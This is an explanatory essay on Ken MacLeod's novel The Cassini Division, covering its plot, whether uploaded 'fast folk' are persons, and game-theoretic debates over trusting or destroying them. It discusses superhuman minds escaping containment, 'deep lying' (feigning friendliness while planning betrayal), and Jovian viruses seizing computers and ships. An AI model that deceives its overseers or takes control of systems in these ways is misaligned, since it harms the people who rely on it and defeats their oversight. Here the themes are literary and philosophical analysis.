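# The fast folk in Ken MacLeod's The Cassini Division

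## What happens in The Cassini Division, and who are the fast folk?

*The Cassini Division*, a science fiction novel by the Scottish writer Ken MacLeod, describes a standoff in the 24th century between ordinary humans and the fast folk. The fast folk are human minds copied into computers, and the descendants of those minds, and they run far faster than any brain. Most of the active ones live in the atmosphere of Jupiter, and the humans call these the Jovians. A human military force, the Cassini Division, watches them from orbital forts and from the moon Callisto, and its officers have a plan to kill them all.

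Orbit published the book in London in 1998, and Tor published it in New York in July 1999. SF Encyclopedia's *MacLeod, Ken* lists it as the third of four Fall Revolution novels, after *The Star Fraction* (1995) and *The Stone Canal* (1996) and before *The Sky Road* (1999). Publishers Weekly's *The Cassini Division* (1999) pointed out that it was the first of MacLeod's novels to appear in the United States, so many American readers met the fast folk without having read the two earlier volumes of their history. *The Sky Road* doesn't continue the story, because, as Jo Walton explains at Reactor, it and *The Cassini Division* are alternate futures branching from the earlier books.

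### Uploading and the Singularity

Uploading means copying a mind from a brain and running the copy as a program on other hardware. In *The downloadable boy*, an excerpt from the novel published in the magazine Salon (MacLeod, 1999), the narrator, Ellen May Ngwethu, dreams that she is back in 2062, drinking on a derelict space station. She is arguing about uploading, which she calls dying, with a boy of about nineteen who calls it transcending and can hardly wait to be rid of his body. The procedure in the novel destroys the brain, stripping it away layer by layer and modeling it on a computer.

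Once a mind is a program, whoever controls the hardware can copy it, store it or speed it up. The fast folk are named for their speed. According to LibraryThing's description of the novel, they run at a thousand times the human pace, so an upload would experience a thousand years in each calendar year.

The other idea behind the book is the Singularity, which MacLeod drew from a then-recent debate. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, used the word for the point at which technology produces intelligence greater than human. After that, the greater intelligence drives progress, including the creation of still greater intelligences in still less time, and the models people use to foresee the future stop working. Vinge, himself a science fiction writer, expected this between 2005 and 2030 and named four routes to it: computers that "wake up", networks that do the same, very close links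 between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. Uploading isn't one of the four, but Vinge did discuss sped-up human minds, which he called "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would take more than faster thinking. Vinge doubted that running a dog's mind at high speed for a thousand years would produce any human insight. MacLeod's fast folk seem to start as the weak kind and become the strong kind, since some of them grow into creatures equal to a million minds.

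Vinge also argued that nobody could keep even a weakly superhuman mind locked up. A prisoner that thinks a million times faster than its jailers has almost two years to plan for every minute that passes for them. The Cassini Division has nevertheless contained the fast folk for generations. Allbery (2023), in *The Cassini Division, by Ken MacLeod*, could think of no other science fiction novel in which a sudden Singularity happens and unmodified humans fight it to a standstill. This is believable only because the fast folk had already collapsed once on their own.

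### How the fast folk came to Jupiter

Ellen tells the history in the first chapter of the novel, which *Divisions* (MacLeod, 2009) reprints with *The Sky Road*. She is more than two hundred years old, was there when the history began, and has spent much of her life fighting the beings she describes. One reviewer at LibraryThing calls her "not a profoundly reliable narrator", which seems fair, so a second account helps. The best is *MacLeod's Cassini Division* (Hanson, 2000), in which the economist Robin Hanson summarised the whole plot for a mailing list whose members mostly looked forward to uploading. He remarked that people like them were clearly the villains.

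In the middle of the 21st century, with Earth in bad shape, the people living in space split into two factions. One wanted to help Earth, while the other, the Outwarders, wanted to leave it behind and take over the universe. The boy in Ellen's dream talks like an Outwarder. He considers Earth's ten billion people doomed, plans to edit their suffering out of his view, and hopes to turn dead matter into thinking matter. At some point, according to Hanson, the Outwarders seized a large stock of resources by force, killed many of the other settlers, and uploaded more of them to serve as slaves.

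Ellen's parents were apparently among the victims. Near the end of the dream, their faces smile and say goodbye to her from a television screen while pipes suck the brains out of their twitching bodies. The dream is poor evidence for the details, but Kara.Reviews' *Review of The Cassini Division* likewise describes forced uploads whose labour went into building the wormhole.

That wormhole was the Outwarders' great project. They moved to Jupiter and made millions of copies of uploaded minds to do the drudgery. They broke up Ganymede, Jupiter's largest moon, which left a ring of debris and machinery around the planet, and then opened a gate in space-time. The gate is called the Malley Mile because it is sixteen hundred metres across, about a mile, and the physicist Isambard Kingdom Malley had worked out the theory behind it. The ring also gave the human force its name. The real Cassini Division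 is a dark gap in Saturn's rings, and somebody borrowed the name as a joke for the soldiers around Jupiter.

A group of ordinary humans went through the gate and founded New Mars, a colony that one LibraryThing reviewer puts some 10,000 light-years away. It is anarcho-capitalist, with markets and private contracts but no government. *The Stone Canal* tells that story. The colony matters in *The Cassini Division* because the colonists have fast folk in storage, whom somebody could one day switch back on.

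Then the builders collapsed. Ellen says their minds "hit some limit in processing-speed, or attained enlightenment, or perhaps simply wandered", so evidently nobody on the human side knows why. Hanson describes them as stuck in virtual reality, gazing at their navels. Vinge's essay suggests that after a few thousand years, a mind that never grows would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. That would fit the builders, though MacLeod may not have had it in mind. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would reach that point within a few calendar years.

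Most of the fast folk disintegrated. The rest drifted down into Jupiter's atmosphere and, by MacLeod's account, recovered some kind of contact with reality. The Jovians whom Ellen wants to destroy in 2303 are therefore mostly not the people who did the killing and enslaving. David Langford, in a review reprinted on Hachette Australia's page for *The Cassini Division*, writes that the original fast folk crashed and that their descendants harass Earth.

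The harassment began a few years after the collapse, with a burst of computer viruses carried by radio. Ellen says the viruses failed to take over every computer in the solar system but crashed them all. She is guessing that the Jovians wanted to take over the computers, because no human had talked with them or heard anything from them except the viruses. Rawdon (2000), in *Ken MacLeod*, adds that the signals damaged the minds of people who picked them up on radio receivers.

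Earth went into what Ellen calls the dark century. She blames capitalism for the Fall, the Greens for a plague known as the Green Death, and the Outwarders for the Crash. Allbery similarly reads the disaster as only partly the Outwarders' doing, since politics, religious fundamentalism and disease were already contributing to it. The Solar Union, a stateless socialist society, emerged from the ruins and has about thirty billion people by 2303. Its philosophy, the true knowledge, bases cooperation on self-interest and power.

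### Computers without electronics

Jupiter is still broadcasting the viruses when the novel opens, which makes electronic computers and ordinary radio dangerous anywhere in the solar system. The Solar Union therefore computes with mechanical and chemical machines. These are slower than electronics, as Kara.Reviews notes, but the Union accepts the loss of speed to keep the viruses out.

Roughly, a radio virus needs a circuit that picks up its signal and a machine that runs what the circuit receives. Moving parts don't respond to radio waves, so they can't pick up the signal. Allbery also describes the Division's computers as "non-Von-Neumann". An ordinary von Neumann machine keeps instructions and data in the same memory, so something that arrives as data can end up running as a program. Without that shared memory, it is much harder for a virus to get in.

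All of this technology is sophisticated. The Division can manufacture at the scale of nanometres, and Ellen's spacesuit can turn itself into an evening dress, a small monkey or a dish aerial. When she reports to Callisto in the first chapter, she sends a narrow radio beam to a relay, which passes the message on by laser because the Jovians can't overhear or interfere with a laser. On Earth, avoiding electronics has become a cultural habit. At the party where the book begins, one guest is happy to move atoms with mechanical linkages but finds "all that electronic quantum stuff" spooky, and a young man has built himself a film camera.

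### From the party to the comets

That party takes place in the early summer of 2303, on top of a kilometre-high tower in the Azores. Ellen has come to see Jonathan Wilde, a copy of a man who died in the 21st century. Wilde came out of the wormhole from New Mars five years earlier with a companion, Meg, whose human personality runs on an artificial intelligence. Ellen wants to know the route through the wormhole because the Division is worried about the stored fast folk at the other end and what the colonists might do with them. Wilde refuses, as he has before, because he doesn't trust the Solar Union to leave New Mars alone. He also tells her she doesn't need the route to fight the Outwarders.

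The next morning she hopes that she is pregnant, and thinks the war will be over before it shows. The Jovians show signs of waking up, and the Division plans to strike without warning. Until now it has destroyed anything that rose out of Jupiter's atmosphere. According to a LibraryThing reviewer, it now plans to wipe out the Jovians by bombarding them with comets, despite objections from "appeasers" who think the Jovians are conscious, harmless, or both.

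Wilde is no help, so Ellen goes looking for Malley. He lives in what is left of London among the non-cooperators, people who have stayed outside the Union and still trade for a living. On the way she meets Suze, a young sociologist who helps her find him and later joins the mission. Malley, the great physicist, turns out to be a drunkard who teaches the locals how to build and use radios, among other things. According to a reader's summary on LibraryThing's *The Cassini Division* page, the non-cooperators try to stop the visitors from taking their professor away, and the party has to escape from Ealing College. Ellen gets Malley to her ship, the *Terrible Beauty*, and takes him to Callisto.

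According to Hanson, the humans are on the verge of destroying the Jovians when they decide to try talking first. They find beings on Jupiter who seem reasonable. The humans ask them to stop the viruses and to explain how to steer through the wormhole to New Mars, and the Jovians do both. Ellen herself spends some time as an upload in the course of the book.

The agreement is remarkable after two centuries of siege, and it gives Ellen the route that Wilde had refused her. She leads a mission through to New Mars, where she has to deal with David Reid, among others. Reid is a founder of the colony and a central figure in *The Stone Canal*. After this contact, many groups of colonists see Jupiter as a market. The Division doesn't want them to come and warns them about the viruses, but they send their ships through the wormhole anyway.

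Viruses then take over the ships. Hanson traces them only to "somewhere on Jupiter" and names no sender. They may come from the Jovians who made the agreement, from another Jovian faction, or from the old broadcasts. Allbery praises MacLeod for seeing that beings on the far side of a Singularity needn't all have the same intentions. If that is right, the seizure of the ships shows only that something on Jupiter was hostile. Without finding out what, the Division treats the seizure as sufficient reason to kill every mind on the planet, and kills them all. According to Fantasy Literature's *The Cassini Division by Ken MacLeod*, Ellen makes the decision to attack at the climax.

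The means are almost certainly the comets, which were the plan from early on. Publishers Weekly describes a closing battle in space with "comets used as superweapons", and Langford writes of a "planet-wrecking doomsday weapon", which sounds like the same thing. The fate of the fast folk stored on New Mars is less clear. In the discussion of Shalizi (2015), *The free development of each is the condition of the war*, one reader of the novel recalled, without being sure, that the colonists exterminated their fast folk too.

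Ellen survives, but she doesn't seem to get home. Her narration in the first chapter hints at this. She doubts that the tower in the Azores still stands, says that the North Atlantic is "probably, even now" an ocean, and tells her audience to look up the Berlin Wall in the files, as if they had never lived anywhere near Earth. Two of the readers who answered Shalizi remembered the Division's survivors as a socialist remnant out in space. One remembered it as a caricature of communists plotting conquest, the other as a refuge for New Martians who had had enough of capitalism. The book's last line is "Our day will come, again."

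Reviewers have mostly liked the novel but complained about its ending. Langford found it "just a trifle too glibly resolved". Kara.Reviews thought the resolution rushed and disliked that Ellen turns out to have been right about everything. That view of Ellen assumes the Jovians broke their word, which Hanson's account leaves open. Shalizi (1999), in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, enjoyed the book enormously but could not tell whether its heroine had saved the human race, committed the largest mass murder in history, or both.

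## Are the fast folk persons?

Most people in the Solar Union would say the fast folk are not persons. They think uploads are, in Hanson's words, "just machines without any inner life worth considering", which makes a plan to bombard Jupiter with comets much easier to accept. Glenn (2020), in *Diamond Age 75 (53)*, sees the novel's central philosophical question as whether an uploaded mind is a person or "just a sentient virus". Even someone who calls an upload a sentient virus grants it more than most people in the Union do, since anything sentient has experiences.

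### What the Solar Union believes

Ellen's choice of words illustrates the view. At the party in the Azores, she thinks of Wilde as "just a clever copy" of a human being, and she would have no qualms about forcing him to reveal the route through the wormhole. To her, Meg is "the autonomous AI", and the pair are "products of the enemy". She imagines having to treat them as an "outbreak" and hit them with an orbital "zap". An ecologist at the same party uses both words for his job, which is burning out runaway replicators, whether living things or nanomachines. Before an ordinary zap, he and his colleagues walk through the danger zone to check that nobody is there and to record any unknown species. Wilde and Meg would get no warning or evacuation. Ellen wishes she could call Wilde "neighbour", as people in the Union call each other on first meeting, but she can't.

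According to Kara.Reviews, Ellen reasons that an upload is a stored copy of a mind and that running the copy only simulates the person. The Union's everyday machines probably encourage this view. Her spacesuit talks, begs with big pleading eyes for an ashtray and, she says, has good taste in clothes, yet she treats it as equipment.

Some philosophers have reached similar conclusions by imagining odder machines. David Chalmers recounts two examples in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. Ned Block imagined the population of China carrying out the functions of a brain, and thought it bizarre to suppose that a group mind would result. John Searle imagined water pipes or wind machines in the same role, and denied that the pipes would be conscious. The Union's mechanical computers are quite close to Searle's example.

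The view runs at least three claims together:

- Uploads are not conscious. They have no experiences, and there is nothing it is like to be one.
- A copy is not the original person. This is why Ellen calls uploading dying.
- Uploads have no moral standing, so nobody wrongs them by deleting them.

In a 2010 paper on the Singularity, Chalmers separates consciousness from identity by imagining a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of himself. The duplicate would have the same conscious states, but if somebody killed Chalmers and spared the duplicate, Chalmers would still be dead. He then imagines a man called Dave whose brain survives uploading, leaving both a BioDave and a DigiDave. BioDave would naturally keep Dave's possessions and friends, but Chalmers thinks DigiDave "presumably has some rights" as well. So even if Ellen is right that uploading kills you, the upload could still be a person.

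Philosophers are split on the identity question. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 of them about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds a duplicate out of new matter. Of those surveyed, 38% accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and 31% toward the view that the person dies.

The Division's practices also suggest that being a copy does little to settle whether someone is a person. Its members back up their minds before dangerous missions, and the Division loads these backups only into cloned human bodies. Ellen regards whoever wakes up as a copy of the original. Presumably she doesn't regard her copied comrades as disposable too, or nobody would bother with backups. The claim that a copy isn't the original also hardly applies to the Jovians, most of whom are descendants of uploads and never had a human original. If they aren't persons, it must be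 for some other reason, most obviously that they feel nothing.

The true knowledge doesn't grant independent moral standing to anybody, human or not. Allbery quotes its creed, which includes the line "Nothing matters, except what matters to you." A strict believer could accept that the Jovians are conscious and bomb them as readily as if they were mindless. But the Division's "appeasers" object partly because they think the Jovians are conscious, so people in the Union seem to care about consciousness more than their philosophy requires.

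### Ellen's change of mind

According to Hanson, Ellen's time as an upload makes her realise that she was wrong and that uploads do have an inner life. This is effective drama because she has strong motives to stay unconvinced. According to Fantasy Literature, MacLeod doesn't reveal his own view of what the fast folk are until the climax, but Hanson evidently took Ellen's discovery as the book's answer.

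Ellen's memory of being conscious while uploaded is weak evidence that uploads are conscious. Suppose the upload was a perfect working model of her brain but wasn't conscious. It would still have reacted to everything as she would, and it would have said that it was conscious. Once its memories were in her own brain, she would remember having been conscious as an upload, even though the upload had experienced nothing.

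If Ellen's upload was an exact functional duplicate, her report would be equally likely whether or not the upload was conscious, so it shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the probability that it was. Her conversion isn't evidence of consciousness either, because a mindless duplicate of Ellen would have gone through the same conversion.

Murray Shanahan's *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes a similar problem for a real theory, integrated information theory. Two of the theory's leading supporters, Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, deny that a digital simulation of a brain would be conscious. Shanahan imagines a follower of the theory having their neurons replaced one by one with digital substitutes. The follower insists throughout that they are conscious, although according to the theory their consciousness is fading away. Someone in this position has to give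 up either the theory or the conviction that they are conscious, and Ellen gives up the theory.

Ellen had better evidence while she was an upload. If she was having experiences then, she knew it as surely as anyone does. Now that she is back in her body, she has only a memory of it, and her comrades have to rely on what she tells them.

A sceptic who dismisses her word may seem to have no reason to believe anyone else's. According to *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026), all empirical tests of consciousness ultimately rely on reports and other behaviour, such as what people say they perceive when researchers show them a stimulus. If a machine could do the same processing and give the same answers without experiencing anything, no such test could detect consciousness in humans or anything else.

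The sceptic could count reports only when they come from a brain. Sceptics know from their own case that a brain can produce experience, and other humans have brains much like theirs. This lets them accept that the Union's thirty billion people have experiences without accepting that the fast folk do. But the argument now depends entirely on biology, and the reports add nothing to it. The sceptic is also generalising from a single brain and assuming that its living tissue is what matters, which is the point in dispute, since it might equally be the way the parts are organised.

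### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The best-known argument against the sceptic involves changing an ordinary brain gradually. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a vivid version in *Mind Children* (1988). A robot surgeon scans a thin layer of a conscious patient's brain, simulates it on a computer and lets the patient switch back and forth between the tissue and the simulation. When the patient is satisfied that the two feel the same, the surgeon removes the layer and starts on the next, until the skull is empty. The procedure in MacLeod's novel is similar, but in Ellen's dream her parents can't switch back and forth.

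Chalmers's 2010 paper has a stricter version:

1. A tiny device attaches itself to one neuron, learns to do exactly what the neuron does, and takes its place. The other neurons receive the same signals as before, so nothing else in the brain changes.
2. More devices replace more neurons until no living ones remain. The person behaves the same throughout and, if asked, still claims to be conscious.
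3. Consciousness must have vanished suddenly at some step, faded over many steps, or stayed.
4. If it vanished suddenly, then replacing one component took the person from full experience to none. Chalmers would replace that component in smaller pieces and ask again. Either the loss turns out to be gradual after all, or it comes down to a single neuron or less, which he finds extremely unlikely.
5. If it faded, then somebody halfway through has lost much of their experience and hasn't noticed. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, retells Chalmers's example of a basketball game. The halfway person sees the bright red and yellow uniforms as tepid pink and murky brown and hears the roaring crowd as a distant rumble, but sincerely describes vivid colours and loud noise. Chalmers finds this implausible too, in a rational person whose brain is working normally.
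6. So consciousness most likely stays, and the fully replaced brain is conscious.

The Outwarders didn't work this slowly, but that probably doesn't matter. Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015), ask why a stream of consciousness should depend on the speed of the procedure when every speed yields an identical product. They are asking about survival, but the argument is easier to make for consciousness, because if the slowly made product has experiences, an identical one made in an instant should have them too. Chalmers concludes that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. He thinks simulated consciousness would be real consciousness, just as a simulated computer is a computer, even though a simulated rainstorm isn't wet.

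The most damaging objection is to step 5. Eric Schwitzgebel calls the argument enticing in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024) but doesn't think it succeeds. The replacement parts are meant to send the rest of the brain exactly the signals that the old neurons would have sent. Suppose they have taken over the region that handles thirst. When the patient checks whether she still feels thirsty, she gets the usual signal and concludes that she does, whether or not any feeling is left. So, as Schwitzgebel argues in *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025), introspection should fail in just this kind of case. A sceptic who distrusts the fully replaced person has no reason to trust the half-replaced one, and had the same reason to distrust Ellen.

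Chalmers's defence is that nothing in the halfway person has malfunctioned, because every part does what it always did. Block replies that this begs the question. Mogensen finds Block's complaint understandable, but wouldn't be surprised if somebody found a way to fix the defence.

Mogensen resists the argument differently, by supposing that an experience just is a certain pattern of activity across a whole brain, much as water is H2O. As the devices take over, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it is still *brain* activity. Halfway through, there is no definite answer to whether the person is having the original experience, but they definitely aren't having a dimmer one. The experience therefore neither fades gradually nor stops suddenly. This reply assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries and that conscious brain activity is holistic, and Mogensen grants that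 both assumptions are controversial.

There is also some doubt about step 1. Schwitzgebel cites several philosophers who think a strict silicon duplicate of a brain is probably impossible, because neurons depend on low-level chemistry such as the diffusion of nitric oxide. MacLeod can stipulate that uploading works, but an upload could talk and plan like Ellen without matching her neuron for neuron, and the argument covers only exact matches.

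A determined sceptic can still deny that the fast folk are conscious, but only by believing that living cells contribute something to experience beyond what they do for thought or behaviour. Chalmers knows of no principled difference of that kind between neurons and silicon. He admits that nobody has any idea how silicon could be conscious, but the same is true of neurons.

He also expects that most people would stop doubting once their friends and relatives had been partially uploaded and still behaved normally. The Union has had no such experience. The uploads its people remember were taken by force or left as enemies, and Wilde and Meg have only been around for five years. Even so, the guests at the party happily treat them as celebrities, and Ellen herself is fond of Meg.

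None of this applies directly to the Jovians, because after countless generations of change they are no longer duplicates of human brains. Schwitzgebel's preferred argument might apply to them. He imagines a universe with at least a thousand species that make long-term plans, use language and cooperate on complex projects. If only humans among them were conscious, humans would be suspiciously special, as if they lived at the exact centre of the universe. The Jovians can negotiate and can explain how to steer through a wormhole, so they seem to be the kind of species he describes. Schwitzgebel doesn't think clever behaviour proves consciousness, since chess computers beat experts without being conscious. His argument gives only a presumption that the Jovians are conscious, but it is probably the best reason to think they are.

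### What the concession changes

If the fast folk are persons, the Division's comets kill people on an enormous scale. Chalmers writes that switching off a simulation with conscious AI systems living inside it would be "a form of genocide". He suggests slowing the simulation down instead, but the Division can't do that because it doesn't control the hardware on Jupiter. Shalizi's worry that Ellen may be a mass murderer makes sense only if the fast folk are persons.

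The killing might still be self-defence, but killing persons needs a much stronger justification than deleting software. An engineer can wipe an infected computer because it is a nuisance, without wronging the clean files. Someone who kills persons in self-defence has to show that the threat was grave and that nothing milder would have stopped it. It also matters whether the dead were the ones making the threat. The Division can't tell, since it never finds out which Jovians, if any, seized the colonists' ships.

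Self-defence may not be the only motive. Goodreads' *The Cassini Division Quotes* includes a speech, almost certainly Ellen's, in which the speaker doesn't believe in justice but wants "defence, and deterrence, and revenge". Anyone who wants revenge on the fast folk is already treating them as persons, because revenge, unlike defence, makes no sense against a mindless program.

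## Should the humans have trusted the fast folk or destroyed them?

Ellen has to defend the comet bombardment in an argument with Mary-Lou Smith, a Solar Council delegate who wants to give the Jovians a chance. Both women argue from the true knowledge but draw opposite conclusions. Their exchange came up repeatedly in a May 2015 online seminar on MacLeod's fiction at the blog Crooked Timber. The seminar included Shalizi's essay and one by the political scientist Henry Farrell, and MacLeod wrote a reply.

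### The true knowledge

Ellen says, in a passage Shalizi quotes, that a group of Japanese and Korean bonded labourers worked out the philosophy called "the true knowledge" in a labour camp. The camp library had only old copies of Stirner, Nietzsche, Marx, Engels, Dietzgen, Darwin and Spencer, because the employers had banned all twentieth-century thought. The labourers treated these books as definitive and combined them with their own bitter experience. The philosophy's name translates their Korean phrase for modern enlightenment.

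Its bleak premises are that living things survive by breaking down other matter and, if need be, other life, so successful life is successful aggression, and that nothing exists except matter, forces, space and time, which together make power. "Might makes right, and power makes freedom." You may do anything you have the power to do, and you had better do what is in your interests. You fight other people when their interests conflict with yours and join them against everybody else when their interests coincide with yours.

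This may seem an odd belief for socialists. Shalizi reconstructs the missing step, which is that a united working class is stronger than anything else in capitalism, so a selfish but weak person should join it. He finds the step plausible but not compelling. A member of the ruling class could use the same premises to defend every privilege, and a worker who sees no united class to join might do best to obey.

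Allbery doesn't believe the true knowledge could govern anybody. Most people want predictable rules so they can plan their lives and stop thinking about politics, and they wouldn't put up for long with coalitions constantly testing their strength. This seems right if the creed is taken literally. Ellen does say that the Union replaced morality with convention, and conventions can be as predictable as laws. But then the conventions govern people, and the creed only explains why a selfish person would follow them.

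MacLeod wanted the true knowledge to be a tough-minded defence of quite moderate social democracy, not of permanent brawling. In *Response*, MacLeod (2015) traces the idea partly to a line in Robert Heinlein's *Starship Troopers* that describes voting as a use of force. If a vote is force, poor people who vote for their own interests are using their might and need no moral theory to justify it. He thinks the true knowledge was compatible with moderate social democracy from the start, "even if Ellen May is not".

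Another of his sources was Dora Marsden, an English feminist and editor who wrote in 1914 that all growing life-forms are aggressive. MacLeod thinks she also described a baby's smile as a weapon in its struggle for existence. The novel has a version of this idea, which Ellen calls the "second iteration" of the true knowledge. Power over others can come from being valued by them, not only from being able to destroy them. Infants and many animals have this power over us because natural selection has built our valuing of them into our nervous systems.

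This is the most hopeful part of the philosophy for humans near Jupiter, who could be safe beside much stronger beings if those beings valued them. But according to the same passage, we could probably stop valuing infants if we wanted to. A commenter on Shalizi's essay called it a cop-out because people who can rewire their brains can define "humanity" as broadly or narrowly as they like. The problem is worse with the Jovians, since a program is presumably easier to edit than a brain. The boy in Ellen's dream already planned to edit other people's suffering out of his view.

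### Ellen's case and Smith's reply

Ellen's case for destruction goes roughly like this:

1. Good means good for us. If the Jovians flourish at our expense, their flourishing counts for nothing.
2. The Jovians' interests conflict with ours. Before they uploaded themselves, the Outwarders bragged that humanity would go extinct and that they would take the planets apart, including Earth, as Sullivan (2000), in *Re: MacLeod's Cassini Division*, recalls. Their descendants may still want the matter that humans live on.
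3. The Jovians are more capable than we are. If they get out of Jupiter, we lose.
4. We can't bind them or trust them. Sullivan's phrase for the worry is "deep lying": a superhuman mind could be honest, or could be planning to turn on us later, and we would have no way to tell which.
5. We can destroy them now, and we may not be able to later.

The fourth premise matters most because it means nothing the Jovians do can reassure her. If they are friendly and persuasive, she has more reason to worry. Molloy (2000) made this point to the same mailing list in *Re: MacLeod's Cassini Division*, arguing that fast folk who could talk us into welcoming them would be much more dangerous than fast folk who couldn't.

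Ellen also prefers not to put her case to the public, though thirty billion people would have to live with the consequences if she were wrong. SF Reviews notes that she has to act secretly and quickly because the rest of civilisation might have moral qualms if it had an informed choice. This secrecy is hard to reconcile with a philosophy that bases the Union on everybody's interests.

Smith starts by asking why more powerful and intelligent beings should be worse than us, when it would be more reasonable to expect them to be better. This argument isn't strong, because the true knowledge gives no reason to think that power makes anybody kinder, and the Outwarders became killers and slave-drivers as their power grew. Ellen answers with her first premise, "Because good means good for us!"

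Smith then accepts the premise and asks who "us" is. She argues that humans, posthumans and everything else with a mind are machines in a mindless universe, and that they ought to work together against it if they can. "It's the possibility of working together that forges an *us*," she says, and there is a "them" only when working together is impossible. *Rationalism and the True Knowledge* (Farrell, 2015) quotes another speech, in which she tells the war party that two centuries of conflict have let their dislikes "rankle into hatred". She says they have stressed struggle so far above cooperation that they have turned the true knowledge into a lie.

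This is a much better argument, because Ellen can accept it without giving up any of her selfishness. To declare the Jovians enemies, she has to show that cooperation with them is impossible, not just that they are strange or that they are programs. That brings the dispute back to her fourth premise, a claim she has never tested about how the Jovians would behave.

Ellen loses to Smith's side in the debate over whether to bomb the Jovians or try to communicate with them (Yee, 2003). Shalizi also thinks she has "very much the worse" of the argument, because the reasons for cooperating apply to any sort of organism, including Jovians. He suggests that her overuse of one part of the true knowledge drives the whole plot.

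But he says Ellen has the weaker case unless she can destroy the fast folk, since that would leave no power to unite with or fear. This is a very large exception, because she proposes to destroy them. If the comets work, the true knowledge provides no argument against using them.

### A game for two bandits

Shalizi uses two bandits, Alice and Babur, to explain the logic of cooperation. If they cooperate in robbing villages and caravans, each takes $1,000. If they turn on each other, neither can rob effectively and both get nothing. If only one turns on the other, the traitor gets $2,000 and the victim loses $500.

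If they meet only once, each does better by betraying the other. If Babur cooperates, Alice gets $2,000 by betraying him and only $1,000 by cooperating. If Babur betrays her, she gets nothing if she also betrays him, but loses $500 if she cooperates. Babur can reason the same way, so both end up with nothing.

This changes if the choice is repeated. Suppose that one betrayal ends the partnership for good, and that Alice gives the next round a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the round after that *w*², and so on. The weight combines her patience with the probability of another round. Loyalty is then worth 1,000 × (1 + *w* + *w*² + …) = 1,000/(1 − *w*), while betrayal is worth 2,000 once. Loyalty is worth at least as much as betrayal when *w* is at least one half.

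Neel Krishnaswami, commenting on Shalizi's essay, warned that such results depend heavily on the set-up. If both bandits know which round is the last, they will betray each other in that round, so they have no reason to be loyal in the round before it, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier round. If they can sign a binding agreement, the dilemma disappears. Humans and Jovians have no known last round, but they have nobody to enforce a treaty.

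Farrell argues that the fast folk would fail the test of patience. In game theory, the "shadow of the future" is the influence that later rounds have on what players do now, and he thinks it is very short for minds that die or evolve into new beings so quickly. A made-up example shows how much their speed matters. Suppose a Jovian discounts the future by only 0.1% for each year it experiences, and the humans need one calendar year to punish a betrayal. The Jovian experiences that year as a thousand years, so it gives the punishment a weight of 0.999 to the thousandth power, or about 0.37, which is below one half even though the Jovian is far more patient than any human.

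Patience doesn't prevent betrayal if one betrayal can eliminate the other side. Suppose Alice can kill Babur as she betrays him, and can then rob just as well alone, at $1,000 a round. Losing the partnership was the only punishment for betrayal, and it no longer reduces her income. Betraying him now brings $2,000 at once and $1,000 in every later round, so it beats loyalty by $1,000 however much she values the future.

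Jovians loose in the solar system might be in Alice's position, and the Division is already in it because it has the comets. Each side therefore has a reason to strike first and knows that the other does too.

Farrell's other argument applies even if the Jovians are neither impatient nor malicious. A party that is about to become much stronger can't credibly promise not to abuse its strength, because by then nobody could hold it to the promise. It may therefore be rational for the weaker party to go to war while it still can. Farrell notes that this is close to one of the political scientist Jim Fearon's explanations of why rational states fight.

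I think Farrell's argument is the best one available to Ellen, but as it stands it would also condemn the Division. The Division has enough firepower to flatten every state that ever existed on Earth, and the Union has no obvious way to stop it from taking over, yet it doesn't take over. Farrell explains that its members are "part-time altruists" who will die to protect the Union and who refrain from enforcing their interests against it. So a weak party can live next to a much stronger one if the stronger one cares about it, as the second iteration says. Nobody knows whether the Jovians care about humans.

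### An illustrative calculation

The choice between trust and destruction can be put as a simple sum. The letters below are illustrative, and nobody in the novel calculates this way. Let *p* be the chance that the Jovians betray a peace, *L* the loss if they do (the human race), *G* the gain from a peace that holds, and *F* the moral cost of killing the fast folk. Trust has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*. Destruction costs *F*, assuming that it works. So destruction is better only if

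*pL* − (1 − *p*)*G* > *F*.

Suppose first that peace would bring humans no gain, so *G* is zero. If the fast folk are mindless programs, *F* is zero as well, and any chance of betrayal, even one in a billion, is enough to justify destroying them. If killing them is a tenth as bad as losing humanity, *p* has to be more than 10%, and if it is just as bad, no probability is high enough.

If peace would bring a gain, *p* has to be higher to justify destroying the Jovians. With *G* and *F* both at a tenth of *L*, *p* has to be more than about 18%. The gain could be considerable, since the Jovians know how to build wormholes.

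Ellen's case therefore depends mostly on the Union's belief that uploads have no inner life, which lets her ignore how likely betrayal is. Once she accepts that they are conscious, she needs an estimate of *p*, unless she doesn't care about them, as the true knowledge allows. In one passage she reflects that humanity is "indeed evil, from any non-human point of view", and hugs her wickedness "in a shiver of delight".

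The sum also leaves out continuing the siege, which had held for generations. Ellen would answer that the Jovians are waking up and the siege can't last. That may be true, but it doesn't mean they would break a peace.

Estimating *p* means predicting minds far beyond our own. People often compare humans facing posthumans to insects facing humans. In *Singularity*, a post to the mailing list where Hanson and Sullivan later discussed the novel, Finney (1998) pointed out that insects predict us fairly well in the few respects that matter to them. A butterfly avoids large animals, which saves it from some of the people who would catch it, and lice and cockroaches thrive around us. Humans might likewise predict some simple things about posthumans without understanding their thoughts.

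This supports Ellen's case more than Smith's. The butterfly's rule is to treat every large animal as a possible threat, and it works even if the butterfly can't tell a collector from a gardener. Smith needs to know which Jovians will keep an agreement, which is much harder to predict.

The Jovians' good behaviour after first contact doesn't settle whether they could be trusted, either. They were under threat of destruction, so they had reason to do what the humans asked whether they were honest or treacherous. Their explanation of the route to New Mars also led to the traffic that later put ships within their reach.

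### Does the ending prove Ellen right?

Farrell thinks the book justifies Ellen's distrust of the fast folk. In his reading, they cheat at the first opportunity and try to absorb everyone they can reach. He likes that MacLeod avoids the obvious left-wing ending, in which her paranoia would turn out to be baseless. Sullivan also thought that an actual Jovian, not a mindless virus, had taken over the New Martian ship.

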